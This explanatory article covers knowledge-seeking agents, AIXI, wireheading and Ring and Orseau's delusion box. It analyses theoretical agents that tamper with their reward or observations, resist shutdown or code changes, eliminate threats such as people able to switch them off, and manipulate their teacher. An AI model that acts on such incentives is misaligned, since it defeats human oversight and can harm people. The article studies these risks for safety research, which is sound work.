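# Knowledge-seeking agents and why curiosity did not become an AI safety method

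## Reward maximizers, wireheading and early ideas of machine curiosity

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical artificial intelligence whose only goal is to learn about its environment. The AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed such agents in 2011 as an alternative to the usual design, in which a machine pursues a numerical reward. They argued that a sufficiently capable reward-pursuing machine would end up feeding itself false inputs, and that a knowledge-seeking machine would have no reason to. From about 2015, engineers who train neural networks by reward also took up curiosity, but they used it to get machines to explore video games in which random play almost never scores. The argument about false inputs mostly stayed in the theoretical literature.

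### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it as a loop. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and the environment responds with a perception, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to maximize its total reward. Rewards can be very rare. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after all other moves.

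Hutter argued that only the environment should give rewards because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. The reward therefore stands in for human judgement. But the task is defined only in terms of the reward, so an agent can satisfy the definition perfectly by collecting high rewards that no person meant to give.

An agent that starts out ignorant must also choose between *exploiting* what it has learned and *exploring* to learn more. Suppose a delivery robot has found a route that takes twenty minutes. It exploits by driving that route again and explores by turning into an unfamiliar street, which may waste half an hour or may reveal a ten-minute route it can use for every later delivery. In *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates theoretical agents in the browser, Aslanides splits the problem into when to stop using the best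 known strategy and how to search so as to learn the most. Rare rewards make the search harder because an agent moving at random may never find one to learn from. Traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover its lost options, make the search dangerous because an ignorant agent cannot tell in advance which actions lead into them.

### AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer

Marcus Hutter's best-known contribution is an answer to the question of what an agent should do in an unknown world if computing power cost nothing. He called the answer AIXI. It is a universal agent, meaning that it considers every computable environment and plans without any limit on computation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole definition on one line:

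$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment. Given the agent's actions $a$, it prints perceptions $e$, each consisting of an observation and a reward $r$. The subscript $1{:}m$ means "from the first cycle to the last". $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any such program. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs whose output matches everything the agent has received so far and then continues into one possible future. Each remaining program contributes a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program weighs 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

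This weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. It formalizes Occam's razor by treating shorter programs as simpler explanations. AIXI uses it as its prior, the beliefs it holds before seeing any evidence. It then learns by permanently removing from the sum any program whose output contradicts the history. Randomness needs no separate treatment because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

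The sum in the large brackets is the total reward in one possible future, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Sums and maximums alternate to the left of the brackets. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. A chess player who looks several moves ahead does something similar, but assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply, whereas AIXI averages over the possible replies. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action to take now.

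AIXI is a mathematical definition that cannot be run as a program. Hutter calls it limit-computable, which means that a computation can approach the right action but never confirm that it has reached it. A scaled-down approximation by Veness and colleagues learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Orseau, but they acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under Solomonoff's weights, though another agent may do better in any given environment.

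AIXI needs no separate drive to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that it values reducing uncertainty only to the extent that the knowledge is expected to increase later reward, and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough. But Aslanides cites a 2010 result by Orseau showing that in some environments AIXI explores so little that its performance never approaches the best possible.

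The reward $r$ in the formula can be replaced without changing how the agent updates its beliefs or plans. Aslanides writes the formula with a general utility $u$ instead. If $u$ measures learning, the result is a knowledge-seeking agent. The argument for replacing $r$ starts from what such a strong planner would do to maximize it.

### Wireheading

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner reported that an electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. The discovery was an accident. In a 1956 account, quoted in Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds describes an electrode that missed its target. The experimenter gave the rat a mild shock whenever it entered one corner of a box, and it kept returning to that corner. Olds and his colleagues at first took this for curiosity.

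Further tests ruled that out. The team kept the rat from food for 24 hours, then put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. They delivered the shock halfway down the right arm. The rat ran to that point, stopped, and never reached the food. When the team gave a rat a lever that switched on the current, it pressed about once every five seconds. After they cut the power, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds later measured 2,000 presses an hour when the current stimulated parts of the hypothalamus.

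A rat's reward signal normally comes with food and other things it needs, but the wire delivered the signal without them. AI researchers say a machine is wireheading when it similarly gets reward by taking control of the reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The rat had to find its reward by accident, through a wire somebody else had installed, but a strong planner could work out such an opportunity in advance. For example, a robot running AIXI might have a teacher who presses a button to send it a reward between 0 and 1 in each cycle. During training, good work, the teacher's approval, the button presses and the voltage in the wire behind the button all rise and fall together. The voltage would stop matching the others only if the robot took control of the wire. AIXI considers every computable environment, including those in which the voltage alone determines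 the reward.

A hypothetical example shows why a reward maximizer might tamper with its reward. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per cycle, 1,000 cycles remain, and seizing the wire takes 50 cycles and then yields 1 per cycle. Working would earn 600 in total, and seizing the wire would earn 950. If a failed attempt only wastes the 50 cycles, tampering has the higher expected reward once its chance of success exceeds about 8 percent. If the teacher permanently switches the robot off after a failed attempt, the chance must exceed about 63 percent. In both cases, a more capable planner is more likely to succeed and so has a stronger incentive to tamper.

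In a 2012 article, Hutter asked whether an AIXI robot let loose in society would take "drugs", by which he meant hacking its reward system. He thought it probably would not, because it would soon die and so collect little reward in the long run, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's paper on the question. His objection is strong if tampering shortens the agent's life, as heroin shortens a person's, but much weaker if the agent secures its power supply first, and the long-range planning Hutter relies on would lead it to do so. He also raised the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward.

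An agent can also falsify inputs other than reward. A robot whose goal is to see a tidy room can tidy the room, or it can hang a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera. Self-delusion is the general term for an agent altering its own observations so that its goal appears to be met, and wireheading is the case where the observation is a reward. Ring and Orseau built their 2011 argument around the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent change its observations in any way before it receives them.

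### Measuring what an observation teaches

An agent that seeks knowledge needs a measure of it, and the usual choice is information gain: how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. Call the probability of each hypothesis $h$ before the observation the prior, $p(h)$, and its probability after observing $o$ the posterior, $p(h|o)$. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

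$$g(o)=\sum_h p(h|o)\,\log_2\frac{p(h|o)}{p(h)}$$

The quantity is the average logarithm of the factor by which each hypothesis's probability changed, weighted by the new probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability, and one toss comes up heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to 2/3 and the probability that it is fair falls to 1/3. The information gain is $\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{4}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3}$, about 0.08 bits. Tails would have ruled out the two-headed coin and yielded exactly 1 bit. An agent has to choose its action before it sees the result, so it plans with the expected gain. Before the toss, heads had a probability of 3/4 and tails 1/4, so the expected gain was about 0.31 bits.

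If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, the next toss is still as unpredictable as a toss can be, but neither result would change any of the agent's beliefs, so the information gain is zero. An agent that seeks information gain would therefore stop tossing the coin, whereas one that seeks surprising observations would continue forever.

### Curious machines before 2011

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered that distinction twenty years before the knowledge-seeking agent. He was working on controllers with a world model, a module that learns to predict the next input from the current input and action. Existing systems mostly trained such models by exploring at random, so they spent much of their time on things they could already predict. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve the model and looked for a way to reward it.

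Schmidhuber's earlier scheme rewarded the controller whenever the world model's prediction was wrong. As the model learned, its errors shrank, the reward fell, and the controller moved on to something else. Schmidhuber called this boredom. The scheme fails in a partly random world, because the errors never shrink in the random places and the controller stays there. Later researchers named this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. In the 1991 paper, Schmidhuber therefore rewarded improvement in prediction instead of error. An additional network estimates how reliable the model's predictions are, and the controller earns reward in proportion to the change in that estimate. Pure noise earns no reward because the model cannot get better at predicting it. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to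 ten times faster than with random search.

Schmidhuber's algorithm computes the total reward by adding the curiosity term to the external reward, if there is any. Researchers now call this kind of term an intrinsic reward, meaning a bonus that the system computes for itself rather than receives from the task. The bonus does not replace the task reward, so an agent built this way still has an external reward signal that it could seize.

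A few years later, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) used information gain as a reward. Their agent, described in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state and uses the counts to estimate probabilities. Its reward is how much the latest observation changed these estimates. They tried three measures of the change, one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *VASE* (2019), a paper on exploration, calls that divergence "Bayesian surprise" and credits Storck and colleagues with its first use in reinforcement learning.

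Their smaller test world is a corridor of ten states. In each of the first nine, nine of the ten actions do nothing and the tenth moves the agent one state along. In the last state, every action leads to a random one of the ten states, so almost everything there is to learn is at the far end. The curious agent rewarded for the change in entropy did worse than random search at first but better later. After 1,024 trials, the total error of its estimates was 67.73, compared with 2.97 for random search. After 262,144 trials, it was 0.35, compared with 1.07. In a corridor of 100 states with 100 actions, random search needed 1.6 billion steps to get close to a complete model, while the curious agent needed 26 million, about sixty times fewer.

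Corridors like these favor the method, since random wandering is about the worst way to reach the end of one, and Storck and colleagues noted that they had yet to try stronger competitors than random search. Still, unlike a pure surprise-seeker, the agent went to the random state to learn the odds there, and its reward for each action shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times it had tried that action.

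That agent found out by repetition which states paid. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out the best possible plan for gaining information. They assign each action $a$, after a history $h$ and with $\tau$ steps left to go, a "curiosity Q-value":

$$q^{\tau}(h,a)=g(a\|h)+\mathbb{E}_{o|ha}\Big[\max_{a'}\,q^{\tau-1}(hao,a')\Big]$$

The first term is the information the agent expects to gain from the action itself. The second is the information it expects to gain afterwards from wherever the action leads, so it will cross familiar ground to reach an unfamiliar place. Sun and colleagues prove that choosing the action with the highest value maximizes the expected total gain. The proof relies on information gain being additive in expectation, meaning that the gain expected from two steps together equals the gain from the first plus the gain expected from the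 second. The actual gains need not add up this way, because misleading data can push beliefs away from the prior and later data can bring them back, so that every step counts as a gain but the net change is small.

Written out in full, this alternates maximums and averages as AIXI does, but with information gain in place of reward. It is just as impractical to compute directly. With ten actions and ten possible observations, looking five steps ahead means going through ten billion branches. For worlds with a limited number of states, the paper gives an approximation that takes less computation and proves that it converges on the exact values as the agent gains experience. The proof assumes that there are no traps, meaning that every state remains reachable from every other.

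These researchers wanted curiosity to serve other goals. Schmidhuber wanted world models that train faster. Sun and colleagues open by observing that a general AI has to explore its world "to maximize its success". In *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration*, Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues propose curiosity for space probes, which are too far from Earth to steer by hand. They imagine a rover that leaves a plain where the temperature is even, finds a different pattern inside a crater, and studies craters until it can predict the pattern in the next one. They call it unrealistic to send a rover that does only this. Their example of a realistic mission is mining ore, where the amount of ore is the reward and curiosity helps the machine find it.

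The hazards they discuss are also practical. Storck and colleagues warn that curiosity may "kill the cat", meaning that it can slow an agent down at its task. Exploration helped in one of their additional test worlds and hurt in another. Neither their paper nor Schmidhuber's 1991 paper covers agents that tamper with their own inputs.

### Self-delusion and harm

Calling a curious machine safe can mean that it is free from self-delusion, so it gains nothing by falsifying its own observations, or that it is harmless, so it leaves people and what they value intact. Orseau and Ring's 2011 argument is about self-delusion.

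An agent that avoids self-delusion can still be harmful. A machine that seeks true information about the human body has good reason to keep its instruments accurate, but that goal gives it no reason to spare the bodies it studies. Self-delusion does not always cause harm, either. Olds's rat went straight for the current and hurt nobody, although a planner with a thousand cycles of reward to protect might harm anyone who could unplug it. Hutter listed the two matters as separate questions in 2012. He tentatively answered whether AIXI would hack its own reward, but left open whether pure reward maximizers would turn out to be friendly or "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers".

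## 2011: the delusion box and the case for a knowledge-seeking agent

On the question of drug-taking robots, Hutter referred his readers to Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Ring and Orseau begin by objecting that AIXI is separate from the world it acts on, whereas any real machine is part of its world and can tamper with its own wiring. They remove that separation in two stages, first letting the agent rewrite its own observations and then letting the environment rewrite the agent.

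### Four goals for one planner

All the agents in the paper plan in the same way, using a generalized form of the AIXI formula:

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}\,v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

Here $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and $|h|$ is its length in steps. The utility function $u$ scores a history. The horizon function $w(t,k)$ is the weight an agent planning at step $t$ gives to its score at step $k$. The prior $\rho$ gives every possible environment program a probability, and $\rho(h)$ is the total probability of the programs that would have produced the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions. The first line adds the present score to the value of the best next action. The second computes an action's value by averaging over what the agent might observe after it. AIXI is the case in which the score is the latest reward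 and $\rho$ uses Solomonoff's weights.

The four agents differ only in $u$ and $w$:

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Horizon $w(t,k)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for steps up to $m$ ahead, then 0 |
| Goal | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$, so each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction | 1 for a correct forecast of the next observation, otherwise 0 | Same as for the reward agent |
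| Knowledge | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 at exactly $m$ steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is $-\rho(h)$. Before any observation, $\rho(h)$ is 1, and it falls whenever an observation rules out some of the programs. The agent therefore does best by eliminating as many possible worlds as it can.

Suppose the agent considers eight deterministic worlds equally likely. An observation that only four of them would have produced reduces $\rho(h)$ to 1/2. When only one world is left, $\rho(h)$ is 1/8. That world is now eight times as probable as it was, so the information gain is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. As long as every world is deterministic, a less probable history always means a larger information gain. The horizon function makes the agent care only about how much it will know $m$ steps from now, so it will accept less informative observations at first if they lead to more informative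 ones later. This 2011 design is an entropy-seeking agent because it seeks the observations it considers least probable.

### How the box works

Ring and Orseau introduce the box by warning that utility functions are easy to get wrong. If a designer wants a robot to explore and rewards it for moving forward without hitting anything, the robot will soon learn that driving in circles earns the most reward. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world is likely to find a more direct shortcut in the channel that carries its observations.

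The delusion box sits between the agent and the ordinary world, called the "inner environment". Each action consists of something the agent does in the inner environment and a program $d$ that it sends to the box. The inner environment returns an observation, the box applies $d$ to it, and the agent receives the result. At first $d$ changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any function from observations to observations. One function turns every camera image into the same image, and another sets the reward to 1 and leaves everything else unchanged. The inner environment does not receive $d$, so it cannot react to the tampering.

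The agent is not told about the box and has to learn by experiment that part of what it does affects only what it sees. If it never finds the box, it will not use it, whatever its goal. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for $P(DB)$, its probability that the environment contains a delusion box, to be as high as each argument requires. This assumption may not hold, since Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI sometimes explores too little.

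### The agents that use it

The argument about the reward agent compares two bounds. If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. Using the box is therefore worth at least $P(DB)$. Now suppose the agent leaves the box alone, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it then expects in a world that has one. In a world without a box it can get at most 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most

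$$P(DB)\,\bar r+\big(1-P(DB)\big)\cdot 1=1-P(DB)(1-\bar r).$$

The agent uses the box at the latest when the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on not using it:

$$P(DB)>1-P(DB)(1-\bar r)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 per step by honest work will use the box once it is about 67 percent sure that the box exists. One that earns 0.9 needs to be about 91 percent sure. Higher rewards for honest work delay the switch, but unless they are already at the maximum, the threshold stays below 1 and enough evidence will always make the agent switch. The formula also favors honest work because it assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. If the agent expects only $\bar r$ in those worlds, it switches once $P(DB)$ exceeds $\bar r$, which is 50 percent in the first example.

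Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical agent that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. Ring and Orseau mention in a footnote that this precaution would not prevent the problem. Using the box really does raise the agent's utility, so the agent's use of it would meet the proof requirement.

For the goal agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. Let $n$ be the smallest number of observations that can satisfy the goal, and $l$ the number of steps that honest work takes. Honest success is then worth $2^{-l}$, while using the box is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-n}$. The agent uses the box once $P(DB)>2^{\,n-l}$. A robot whose goal is to see a tidy room might need ten steps to tidy it but only two to show itself a picture of a tidy one. It would use the box once it thought the chance that the box existed was above about 0.4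 percent.

That figure is low because the discount is steep. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1 percent instead of 50 percent, the threshold would be about 92 percent. In either case, an agent that becomes sure enough of the box will use it if faking the goal is quicker than reaching it.

The prediction agent does best with inputs it can always predict correctly. A universal predictor makes about $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned the true environment $q$, because every wrong forecast discards at least half of the remaining probability. If the shortest description of the world is 1,000 bits long, the agent may make about 1,000 errors. It makes far fewer before learning that the world contains a box, because the worlds with a box are together more probable than the true world alone. If their combined probability is one in a million, about 20 errors are enough. Once these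 worlds make up more than half of the remaining probability, the agent programs the box to show something predictable from then on.

The goal and prediction agents blind themselves because they have to replace what they see, while the reward agent needs to replace only one number, its reward. Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent to a drug user who can still reason and take in information from the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the box a precise analogy to the rat's lever for the reward agent, and an extrapolation for agents without a reward signal.

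### Why the knowledge agent leaves it alone

A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from an observation it has programmed itself. Once it knows that it has a box, every world it still considers possible would produce the same observation under a constant box program, so that observation rules none of them out. With the box switched on, $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below the combined probability of all the worlds that contain a box, whereas real observations can bring it closer to the probability of the true world alone. In Statement 4, Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

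Suppose four of the eight worlds in the earlier example contain a box. When the agent tries the box and finds that it works, it rules out the other four worlds, which lowers $\rho(h)$ to 1/2. Leaving the box on for another hundred steps would keep $\rho(h)$ at 1/2, whereas two well-chosen observations with the box off could lower it to 1/8. Statement 4 includes the word "consistently" because the first try of the box is informative.

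The same conclusion follows from a tighter argument than the paper's. A box program can make different observations look alike, but it cannot make one observation look like two. The agent can therefore learn anything it would learn through the box by looking directly and calculating what the box would have shown. The inner environment does not receive the box program as input, so it behaves the same way in both cases. For every plan that uses the box, some plan without it therefore leaves $\rho(h)$ at least as low. This holds whether the agent is still learning or already knows its world, provided that it is sure it has a box and considers only deterministic worlds.

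The same argument allows some harmless exceptions. A program that swaps black and white loses no information, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. An agent that has nothing left to learn is indifferent between the box and the world. Under Solomonoff's weights, though, the agent always has something left to learn, because there are always infinitely many programs that match the past and diverge later.

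Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarks that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Statement 4 is also narrower than the statements about the other three agents, which concern agents that learn. It concerns a variant that already knows its environment and uses that knowledge to plan, but still scores histories by $\rho$, as if it did not know. Ring and Orseau say they expect the learning agent to behave similarly, and a few paragraphs later they treat this as established. Orseau published a convergence proof for the agent in a separate 2011 paper, but he later told Muehlhauser, in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that the agent works only in deterministic environments.

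### When the environment can rewrite the agent

The agents described so far are immortal, so they risk nothing by spending their time in a delusion box. Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011) had taken a first step away from this assumption by letting the environment read the agent's code, though not change it. The environment can then offer the agent a reward that depends on what the agent does to itself. The harshest such offer is the Simpleton Gambit, which an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, describes as an extremely high reward for an agent that makes itself unable to do anything except some default action.

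According to Yampolskiy's summary in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), the goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will modify their own code to increase their utility, but an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code will not. A knowledge-seeker therefore values its original code only as a means of learning, and in principle could give it up in an environment where doing so let it learn more.

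The second half of the delusion-box paper lets the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The code sits in the inner environment, although an infinitely fast computer outside still runs it. For comparison, Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. It explores somewhat because it needs to know what might harm it, but in some environments it will stop. Suppose one of its two actions deletes it for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it will never take that action again, so it will never find out if the action has since become safe.

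They then argue that the reward agent becomes a survival agent in a special case where its code can be in only two states. Either the code is intact, or it has become a "simpleton" that always acts in the same way and sets the box to output zeros. The intact agent sets the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, though it still receives the true reward as ordinary information. The reward is therefore 1 when the code is intact and 0 otherwise, which is the survival agent's utility function. The two agents behave identically, and the task that the reward was supposed to encourage no longer affects what they do.

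Ring and Orseau show this only for agents that already know their environment, and suggest it applies more widely "under reasonable circumstances". Even so, the result weakens Hutter's suggestion that AIXI would leave its reward alone because a drugged machine soon dies, since a planner that has falsified only its reward can still see what threatens it.

The goal agent needs a safe place to use the box undisturbed, and the ways Ring and Orseau list to get one include hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats. Those threats include anyone able to switch the agent off or edit its code, a subject the paper comes close to only here. The goal agent may also decide to pursue its goal honestly, unless that looks too dangerous. The prediction agent is in a worse position. It has to learn about the world to stay alive, but learning involves making prediction errors, and it would have to blind itself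 to avoid them.

The knowledge agent must protect its code too, since a simpleton learns nothing. But Ring and Orseau argue that it does not reduce to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler agent that scores 1 whenever its input differs from its forecast. This agent must be intact to be surprised, but staying intact does not guarantee surprise, so it has to keep looking for it. They do not work through the argument for $-\rho(h)$ itself, but it seems to carry over, because an intact agent that watches a constant screen does not lower $\rho(h)$ either. The risk of deletion makes the knowledge agent "somewhat more timorous" but does not change its goal.

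An agent might rewrite its goal instead of its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their own policy or utility function at any time. Its example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The paper proves that an agent has no incentive to do this if it foresees the consequences of the change and judges the future by its current utility function. A knowledge-seeker built this way would predict that its altered self would stop learning, and would give that future a low score.

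Everitt and colleagues call the possibility of self-modification "harmless" under these conditions, meaning that the agent keeps its original goal, whether or not that goal is good for people. Their proof also assumes that the agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes. The Simpleton Gambit violates that assumption because the environment reads the agent's code and rewards the agent for changing it, so the proof does not conflict with the result that Yampolskiy reports.

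Ring and Orseau's work won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can handle any kind of task, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended and keeps dealing with the real world. But they never compare how each agent would affect the people around it, and an agent that stays out of the box will spend more of its time acting on the world those people live in.

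### "Knowledge cannot be faked"

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, asked Orseau for an intuitive explanation of why the knowledge agent does not wirehead. Orseau answered that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge, because it would learn nothing new from information it had put there itself. He said knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he was not certain.

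Orseau also pointed out that a knowledge-seeker does not have to choose between exploring and exploiting, because exploring is how it achieves its goal of learning. He warned against equating knowledge-seeking with becoming able to predict every possible future. An agent with that goal could make its predictions perfect by jumping into a trap where it would observe the same thing whatever it did. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such a move.

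The explanation assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from what it puts into its environment. A universal agent does, because it has unlimited computing power. A real machine might program the box to run a long calculation whose result it could not work out in advance, so every digit would give it new information. "Fake" may be the wrong word for those digits, since they would be mathematical facts, but the machine would learn nothing about the world outside the box. Knowledge-seeking also does not seem to be the only goal that resists the box. Hibbard had already described agents that resist it by scoring a learned model of the world instead of their raw observations.

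### Hibbard's objections

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, became the knowledge-seeking agent's most persistent critic. In his 2012 article, he objected that the agent's utility and horizon functions are too specialized to be of use in other designs, though he did not dispute that the agent would avoid the delusion box. People will want AI systems to do many different things, and this safeguard works only for a machine whose sole purpose is to learn.

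This objection is hard to answer. Adding a desire for knowledge to an ordinary reward would not be enough, because the box can change the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. An agent that valued both could fake the reward and keep learning. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) did suggest a limited use for the utility function $-\rho(h)$, as a training goal that would make an agent learn about its environment before its permanent goal took over.

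In the same book, Hibbard adds that knowledge-seeking agents are susceptible to "unintended instrumental actions", harmful actions that an agent takes because they help it reach its goal. His example is a chess machine that dismantles infrastructure, and even human bodies, for material to enlarge its circuits. A knowledge-seeker would have a similar motive, since more computers and instruments would help it rule out more possible worlds. Even a complete proof of Statement 4 would not resolve this objection, because it is about harm.

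Hibbard's remaining objection is to the argument about the box. He restates Statement 4 to require that the agent cannot predict the environment and that the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. If the box can do that, the agent might stay in it.

The objection fails against the box that Ring and Orseau describe, because the box's program is a function and always turns the same input into the same output. A program that only imitates randomness does not change this, because the agent wrote the program and can compute what it will produce. The argument that a box can merge observations but never split them applies to every deterministic program.

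The result reverses if the box has access to real randomness. Suppose an observation consists of eight bits and the box fills them at random. Each observation then has a probability of 1/256, and ten of them divide $\rho(h)$ by $2^{80}$. An environment in which the agent can predict all but one bit of each observation divides $\rho(h)$ by only $2^{10}$ in the same time. In expectation, no environment is better for the 2011 agent than a box of uniform noise, because observations are least predictable when all of them are equally likely. Such a box would be easy to build, since a camera in a dark room with its sensitivity turned up produces plenty of noise.

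Orseau had already conceded the point about noise, telling Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever and that "one could well consider this" to be self-delusion. Hibbard's objection therefore does not refute Statement 4 for the deterministic box, but it does defeat the suggestion that the 2011 agent would suit the real world, where noise is everywhere. The objection does not apply to the agent's successor in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), which Orseau et al. designed not to treat noise as information.

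## 2011 to 2017: from seeking surprise to seeking information

The 2011 agent would stare at a detuned television because its utility function does not distinguish observations that are unlikely because the agent is ignorant from those that are unlikely because the world is random. Orseau worked out the theory of that agent in a second 2011 paper and fixed the flaw with two colleagues in 2013. The fix also strengthens the argument about the delusion box, at least for agents that cannot reach their own memory.

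### An agent without a teacher

The delusion-box paper gave up reward because an agent can fake it. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) gave it up because reward has to come from a teacher who decides the tasks, so AIXI is not fully autonomous. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), adds that defining general intelligence in a way that depends on a teacher is arguably incomplete. Orseau places his agent halfway between Solomonoff induction, which predicts without acting, and AIXI, which acts for reward. The knowledge-seeking agent acts only to explore its whole world as well as possible.

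Orseau concluded from this, in his interview with Muehlhauser, that epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) and instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals) become the same thing for an agent whose goal is knowledge.

Because a knowledge-seeking agent has no teacher, it has no reward signal to seize control of. But it also lacks the input through which Hutter wanted people to dictate what is good. Orseau counts this autonomy as an advantage, and for a theory of intelligence it may be one. For safety, it is also a drawback, because it removes the usual way of telling a machine what people want.

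The agent's utility has two versions, both based on $\rho(o)$, the probability that all the agent's hypotheses together give to the next observation $o$. The "Square" agent scores $-\rho(o)$ and the "Shannon" agent scores $-\log_2\rho(o)$. Both score highest on average when every observation is equally likely, but they treat rare observations differently. The Shannon agent scores about 20 for a one-in-a-million observation and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. The Square agent scores almost 0 for the one-in-a-million observation and −0.5 for the toss, and it cannot score above 0 for any observation.

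Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the Shannon form and apply it to whole plans. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a plan after history $h$ is

$$V_H(h)=-\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h)\,\log_2\rho(o\mid h),$$

where $o$ now runs over every sequence of observations that the plan could produce up to the last step $m$. This is the entropy of the agent's future, in bits.

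Orseau's main theorem is that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that, with probability 1, the gap between the value of what the agent will do and the value of the best thing it could do from that point shrinks to zero over time. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero, so the agent can keep lapsing forever as long as the lapses become rare. AIXI does not achieve even the weaker version, because it sometimes explores too little. A knowledge-seeker is less prone to under-exploring, because it values trying an untried option if its hypotheses disagree about that option.

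The theorem assumes that the world is computable and deterministic, that the agent has unlimited computing power, and that its horizon function belongs to a certain class. It puts no bound on how long the gap takes to become small. It also measures the gap from the agent's current situation. If the agent burns down a library on its first day and then studies the rest of the town perfectly, its gap still goes to zero, because no plan available after the fire includes the library either. The theorem therefore permits irreversible mistakes, including ones that are mistakes by the agent's own standard, and it does not account for harm to people.

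### Surprise is information plus noise

Suppose an agent has a coin that it knows to be fair and faces a closed door. It thinks a garden and a cupboard are equally likely to be behind the door. Each coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but the agent learns nothing from it. Opening the door also has an entropy of 1 bit, but the agent finds out which of the two is there, so it gains 1 bit of information, which it can gain only once.

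| Action | Entropy | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the fair coin, every time | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Open the door for the first time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Open the door again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
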